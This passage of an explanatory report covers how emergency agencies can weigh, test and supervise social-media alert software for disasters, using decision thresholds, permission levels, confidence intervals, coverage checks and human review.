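| Lancaster bridge | A picture probably made with AI | Network Rail stopped the trains | 32 delayed services | Yes, apart from the delay | An inspection, the same night |
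| Utah and Banjo | A seller's untested claims | The state signed a contract | More than $3.3 million | Only in part | A state audit |

California's wildfires are not in the table because the study of them did not identify any response that a post had wrongly caused.

The harm from an error varies far more than the error rate. About 41% of the earthquake emails were wrong, while about one in ten rescue posts after the Noto earthquake were known to be false. But a false rescue post could do far more harm than a wrong email, because it could send a crew away from someone under a collapsed house.

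Errors also did less harm where staff could quickly check alerts against a source other than posts, such as a seismograph. No such check existed for the people missing from the Harvey data, and nobody at the time could have known which households the posts had left out.

### When to act on an uncertain report

Let p be the probability that a report is true, B the net benefit of acting on a true report, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile on average if

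p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (B + C)

Doctors use the same rule to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* explains how Pauker and Kassirer derived it from four outcomes: treating or not treating a person with the disease, and treating or not treating a person without it. For a rescue, B is the difference in outcome between sending a crew and not sending one when the plea is true, and C is that difference when the plea is false. B is smaller if a neighbour with a boat would probably have reached the family anyway.

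The table applies the rule to invented costs. A rescue that would not otherwise happen is worth 1,000 points. A phone call raises the probability of a rescue by 0.1, so it is worth 100 points before subtracting its cost. A patrol raises the probability by 0.2, so it is worth 200 points before subtracting its cost.

| Action | B | C | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the sender | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
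| Send a patrol to inspect | 198 | 2 | 1% |
| Send a crew while others stand idle | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| Send the last free crew | 680 | 320 | 32% |
| Divert a crew from another plea that is 70% likely to be true | 300 | 700 | 70% |

Sending a rescue crew uses 20 points' worth of fuel and time. If other crews are idle, nothing else is lost, so even a doubtful plea justifies a trip. Sending the last free crew is riskier because someone else may need it while it is away. If there is a 30% chance of that, and the other person would then get no help, the expected loss is 300 points, which raises C from 20 to 320 and lowers B from 980 to 680. When a second plea is already waiting, the crew makes a trip either way, so under the rule, the dispatcher should choose the plea more likely to be true, assuming both households are in equal danger.

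Doctors face the same problem when a treatment is scarce. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* notes that doctors should require a higher probability of disease before giving a treatment that is in limited supply, and a lower probability when the disease is more severe.

The rule also agrees with the earlier calculation for the Lancaster bridge, p > C ÷ L. Stopping the trains costs C whether or not the bridge is damaged, so the net benefit B when it is damaged is L − C, and B + C equals L.

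### Where the numbers come from

No formula can determine B and C. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) calculates when to warn that a bridge may fail, but cautions that its threshold holds only for the costs it assumes. Giving more weight to traffic disruption reduces unnecessary closures, while giving more to deaths and rebuilding produces earlier warnings and more false alarms. A collapse usually does far more harm than a closure, so the method recommends acting while the risk is still fairly low.

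Before a disaster, an agency can ask the people affected how bad a missed event would be compared with a false alarm, so that a controller does not have to decide this during the emergency. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) works through an example for a town on a river. Residents consider a missed flood above 3 metres about as bad as a false alarm, so the town should issue that warning when the probability of such a flood reaches 50%. They consider a miss three times as bad as a false alarm for a flood above 4 metres, which lowers the threshold to 25%, and four times as bad for one above 6 metres, which lowers it to 20%.

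The probability p needs as much care, because a classifier's score of 0.9 may not mean that 90% of such posts are true. Scores are calibrated if they match the share of correct cases. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the rule to alerts about computer attacks and uses calibrated probabilities for this reason. It treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, so staff should investigate any alert with a probability above 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. If an overconfident program scores harmless events at 20%, staff will investigate them all.

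An emergency agency can estimate p from alerts it has already checked. Suppose staff checked 40 pleas with scores between 0.8 and 0.9, and 12 were true. The next plea with a score in that range has about a 30% chance of being true. The base rate may be different in the next disaster, so staff should update the estimate as they check new pleas.

### Waiting for proof also costs lives

Suppose a check would settle whether a plea is true but would delay the crew. If D is the benefit lost through the delay when the plea is true, checking first is better if

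(1 − p) × C > p × D

For example, a dispatcher might have one free crew, a C of 320, and a plea that is 40% likely to be true. If a ten-minute check would do 100 points of harm to a real victim, waiting saves an expected 192 points (60% of 320) and loses 40 (40% of 100), so the dispatcher should check first. If water is close to the ceiling and the same delay would do 500 points of harm, waiting loses an expected 200 points, so the crew should leave at once. Often the crew can set off while someone phones to check, and turn back if the plea proves false.

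According to Ryall, officials treated the first 72 hours after the Noto earthquake as critical for reaching people under rubble. Ten minutes is only 0.2% of that time, but a dispatcher cannot know whether a particular person will survive for three days or half an hour. If an agency required proof before every trip, it would also abandon people whose phones have stopped working, since they cannot answer a call to confirm their plea.

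### Four levels of permission

Dispatchers cannot work out costs in points during a flood, so an agency can do the calculation beforehand and use it to write a short list of the actions staff may take and the evidence each requires. The University of Waterloo's announcement of the wildfire study similarly recommends "clearer escalation thresholds" and rules for when to send more resources.

| Level | What staff may do | Evidence required | Who approves |
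|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Keep the alert on screen and look for related reports | One alert | Nobody |
| Verify | Contact the sender, check cameras, ask a nearby patrol to look | A person has read the post and thinks it may describe a real need or hazard | The analyst on duty |
| Reversible response | Move a crew closer, stop trains, prepare an evacuation | One independent sign that the report is true, or a possible loss so great that even a small p justifies acting | The shift supervisor |
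| Commit scarce resources | Send one of the last crews, order an evacuation, warn the public | Corroboration, or a written reason why waiting for it would be worse | The incident commander, who is in charge of the whole response |

The software may put an alert on the watch list by itself, but only a person can move it to a higher level. Stopping the trains at Lancaster and planning the hospital evacuation in Cloncurry did not require proof of a disaster, because both could be reversed. A tsunami warning belongs at the highest level, because people may get hurt as they flee and may ignore the next warning.

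The same action can move between levels during one night. Sending a boat is a reversible response at eight in the evening, when ten crews are free, but a commitment of scarce resources at midnight, when only one is. The written rule should state the number of free crews at which the stricter level begins, because otherwise staff will probably keep sending boats as they did at eight.

The exception for cases that can't wait is necessary, but commanders could use it to avoid the rule. An agency should record how often commanders use the exception and what the crews find. If they use it for half of all trips, either the checks are too slow or the commanders don't accept the rule.

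### Five tests before use

| Test | What to measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow run through real events | Precision, alerts per shift, and minutes gained over the first emergency call | Staff could not have read all the alerts, or most came after the first call |
| Disasters not used in training | Precision and recall for each disaster separately | Good average results hide a disaster in which the software finds little, or it does no better than a keyword search |
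| Count of missed events | Recall, using a list of events from other sources | The seller counts only events that the software flagged |
| Coverage | Requests found per 100 emergency calls and per 100 damaged homes in each district | A badly damaged district with few or no requests |
| Planted false posts | Share that reach each level of permission, and how long staff take to reject them | Copies move a post up the list, or staff send a crew without a second source |

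In a shadow run, the software works on live data but nobody acts on its output. An agency should make an exception for pleas for rescue. Someone should watch for them, pass them to the dispatchers and record each one they pass on. This makes the test slightly less clean, but ignoring a plea could let someone drown.

The test run should include both a busy and a quiet season, because the fire emails were far more accurate in January than in winter. Power and colleagues planned a sound procedure for the following fire season, which was to read the emails the system sent and also examine the alerts that produced no email, in case those concerned real fires. They also wanted to know whether a classifier trained on one season would work in the next, and whether one trained on Australian posts would work in New Zealand. An agency buying a system should ask the seller the same questions about its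 classifier.

The test on unseen disasters is fair only if the software was not trained or adjusted on any posts from those disasters. Robinson and colleagues first trained their classifier on posts from the alerts they wanted to test it on. They recognised that this would be unfair and trained a new one on older posts. A seller may have made the same mistake without noticing, so an agency should keep a collection of local posts that the seller has never seen.

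### Deciding what counts as a miss

The number of missed events depends on the definitions used, as the results of the Australian earthquake detector show. For the first two months, Robinson and colleagues counted 4 misses alongside the 17 correct emails, a recall of 81%. With the stricter rule that required more than three posts, there would have been 5 misses, a recall of 77%.

The fifth miss was an earthquake that the stricter rule did detect, but only from a later burst of posts. The rule had rejected an earlier burst, so the team counted one miss and one success. For two other apparent misses, the team could find no matching earthquake at a suitable time. One was a post about being woken "last night" by shaking that had happened more than 24 hours earlier. Before the test, an agency should decide how late an alert can be and still count, and what evidence will confirm that an event took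 place.

An agency can then combine the two kinds of error in one score, where lower is better. *Warnings based on risk matrices* gives each false alarm a penalty equal to the chosen probability threshold, and each miss a penalty equal to 1 minus the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, the original detector, with 14 false alarms and 4 misses, scores 14 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.0. The stricter version, with 3 false alarms and 5 misses, scores 3 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.8 = 4.6, so it is the better choice. Even if the fifth miss counts in full, the original is better only if a miss is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

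### Coverage and planted posts

Suppose that in a past flood, residents of one district made 200 emergency calls and the software found 40 requests for help on social media, while residents of another made 150 calls and the software found 3 requests. The software found 20 requests per 100 calls in the first district and 2 in the second, so the agency should not use it to compare need between them. Emergency calls also miss people who need help, especially when lines are busy or networks fail, so the agency should repeat the comparison using a survey of damaged homes.

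Planting false posts in the feed tests the staff as well as the software. The agency should add them only to a private copy of the feed, since publishing them would itself be a hoax. A supervisor who knows which posts are false must be able to stop the exercise before a crew leaves. The false posts should include a real address with an invented family, a district that does not exist, a hundred copies of one plea, and a hundred reworded versions of another. According to The Japan Times (2024), the man who invented a trapped family in Wajima began posting at around 7 p.m., about three hours after the earthquake, so testers should also add the false posts while staff are busy.

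Testers should also plant some credible pleas for help that other users call a hoax, as happened to real requests from Wajima. A team that rejects all the false posts may be rejecting every post, so the testers need to count how many of these pleas it dismisses.

Planting matters most if the agency tests the software on archived posts, because users and platforms may already have removed many of the hoaxes.

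### What 29 correct alerts out of 49 can prove

The Australian earthquake detector's precision of 59% comes from only 49 emails, and chance affects such a small sample considerably. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of long-run precisions that are reasonably compatible with the result. For x correct alerts out of n, the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, is

(x + z²/2) ÷ (n + z²) ± z ÷ (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4), with z = 1.96

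For 29 out of 49, this gives 58.5% ± 13.3 percentage points, or 45% to 72%. The detector could be right less than half the time or nearly three-quarters of the time. Narrowing the margin to about 5 points would require about 370 emails, which would take more than three years to collect at 49 every five months.

Whether the uncertainty matters depends on the action. Suppose a rescue tool had the same record. Even 45% is far above the 0.1% needed to justify a phone call in the invented example, so the agency could let staff phone people. But it could not tell whether to send a crew to an alert before another plea with a 70% chance of being true, because 70% lies inside the interval. An agency can therefore approve the lower levels of permission after a short test, but testing for the highest level may require more events than one county sees in a decade.

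Recall is usually even less certain. The 17 earthquakes found and 4 missed give an interval from 60% to 92%. Even if staff reject all 20 planted false posts, the interval for the share that would deceive them extends to 16%.

These intervals account only for chance, and they assume that conditions stay the same and that alerts are independent. The January replay of the fire emails, with 22 correct out of 22, gives an interval from 85% to 100%, far above the following winter's 48%. Testing in different conditions therefore matters more than collecting many alerts in one season. Alerts about a series of aftershocks or copies of one hoax are not independent, so the true uncertainty is greater than the formula gives.

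### Showing uncertainty on the screen

Douglas and colleagues suggest dividing reports into four groups, using the language model's plausibility score for each report and its stated confidence in that score. Each group has a different use:

- Plausible reports with high confidence can go into a first briefing.
- Plausible reports with low confidence, such as early word of a damaged bridge, are good candidates for checking.
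- Implausible reports with high confidence may be rumours, or real events that the general estimate missed.
- Implausible reports with low confidence can wait.

The third group shows why staff should not delete reports that the software rates as implausible. In March 2025, a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar brought down a high-rise building in Bangkok, far from the epicentre, while the rest of the city suffered little structural damage. A program that relied on regional estimates might have rated the first reports as implausible with high confidence.

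The four groups are a useful idea, but nobody has shown that the scores are accurate. Douglas and colleagues tested whether the scores varied and whether the resulting summaries differed, but not whether the reports were true. They set the cutoffs at the midpoint of each scale and did not adjust them. Many confidence scores were at or near 100, consistent with earlier findings that language models are overconfident. They also had the model score each post three times and averaged the results. Plausibility scores of 5, 5 and 1 would appear as a 4, and the user would not learn that the model had rated the claim implausible once.

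Plain facts are probably more useful to a dispatcher than a score. A label for the invented Mill Street post could read:

- Need: probably a rescue request, though the author does not ask for help
- Place: Mill Street, no house number; two towns in the valley have one
- Sources: one original post, 200 copies
- Independent evidence: river gauge high
- Checked: no reply to a message sent at 02:14

Each line gives the dispatcher a next step, such as finding out which town the author is in. The label should also show its age, because a post may stay on the screen long after someone has rescued the family.

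### Silence is not a sign of safety

After the Noto earthquake, power cuts and broken transmission lines put mobile base stations out of service for long periods, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. If a map shades districts with too few posts to judge, it should therefore also shade districts where posts on all subjects fall well below their usual number. Someone should then call those districts or send a patrol.

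According to Twitter's company blog, USGS staff considered the absence of posts from a populated area a good indication that a reported earthquake was a false alarm. That inference is reasonable in a large city with a working network, but not in a flooded village without power, where silence is likely whether or not people are in danger.

If the software loses its connection to the platform, the map will be empty, just as it is when there is nothing to report. The screen should show when the last post arrived, and a warning should cover the map if the data stops.

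### Logs, the off switch and the public review

For each alert, the agency should log the original post, the scores, the software version, who saw the alert, what they decided and what a crew found. The version matters because a vendor can update a classifier overnight, and earlier results may no longer apply. The agency also needs to keep a sample of the posts the software rejected, within the limits of privacy law, so that it can find requests for help that the software missed.

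One named person on each shift should have the authority to switch the tool off without asking the seller or a committee. That decision is easier with written triggers, such as a failed data connection, a wave of copied pleas, a queue that staff can't clear within half an hour, or three wasted trips in a row. Staff should practise working without the tool, and the screen must show when the tool is off.

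After each disaster, the agency should publish how many alerts it received, how many were correct, false or unresolved, how many times responders went out and found nobody, and how much earlier the tool's alerts arrived than emergency calls. Unresolved alerts need their own category because an empty house does not prove a hoax. The agency should break these figures down by district, without names or addresses.

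The review must also look for people the tool missed. The agency can ask residents of damaged streets whether they needed rescue, where they asked for help and who came. It could also apply the "reverse audit" proposed in the wildfire study to floods, by checking whether badly damaged districts with few posts got enough crews. Publishing the results would also help other agencies, because several counties could combine their counts to get much narrower confidence intervals than any one could alone.

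### Is human review too slow, or only a formality?

Suppose 40 pleas arrive every hour and a person needs three minutes to review each. One reviewer can handle 20 an hour, so the queue grows by 20 an hour. After six hours it holds 120 pleas, and a new one will wait six hours for review. That delay may do more harm than the errors the review prevents.

That is a good argument for a second reviewer, and for automating the steps in which errors do little harm. Software could reply to every apparent plea, ask for an exact address and telephone number, and tell the person to call the emergency number. An unnecessary reply wastes almost nothing, and a useful answer gives the reviewer better evidence. Automatic dispatch is much harder to defend when crews are scarce, because many invented pleas could occupy every crew before anyone noticed. It might be acceptable for a nearby drone or an idle patrol.

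Review can also become a formality. Someone who approves 400 alerts in a shift may stop reading them, and their approval then only makes the agency look careful. Warning signs include an approval rate near 100% and decisions that take two or three seconds. The best test is to add known errors during exercises and count how many the reviewers catch. If they miss half, the agency should not treat their approval as corroboration. It should also give each reviewer fewer alerts or restrict the actions that an approved alert permits.

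### What a small agency can do

All of this takes staff, and an office with one employee cannot run five tests and watch a dashboard through a storm.

Some of the testing takes less work than it might seem. In the Australian work on earthquakes, a classifier trained on 1,000 labelled posts was 89% accurate, compared with 91% for one trained on about twice as many. Accuracy for fires stopped improving at about 400 posts. At nine seconds a post, one person could label 1,000 in two and a half hours. A state or a group of counties could also do the shadow run and the test on unseen disasters once for all its members. Each county would still have to check its own coverage, because only local records show which districts are missing.

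Trained volunteers can do much of the watching and verifying. Purohit and colleagues recommend written agreements with Community Emergency Response Teams in the United States, which have a standard training course and close ties to local agencies, and with Virtual Operations Support Teams, which work mainly online and are more loosely organised. The Portuguese virtual team monitored fires with local and national agencies in 2022, and after the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and Syria it helped locate people who had asked for help on social media. An agreement should let volunteers watch and verify but leave decisions about crews to the agency. It should also list who is on duty overnight, because volunteers may live in the disaster area.

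An agency without the staff or volunteers for even this much should use alerts only as background information, or not buy the software. Either way, it should tell residents plainly that nobody is reading posts for rescue requests, because many will assume that someone is. In a 2010 survey for the American Red Cross that Purohit and colleagues cite, 80% of the public expected national emergency agencies to monitor social media so that they could respond promptly.
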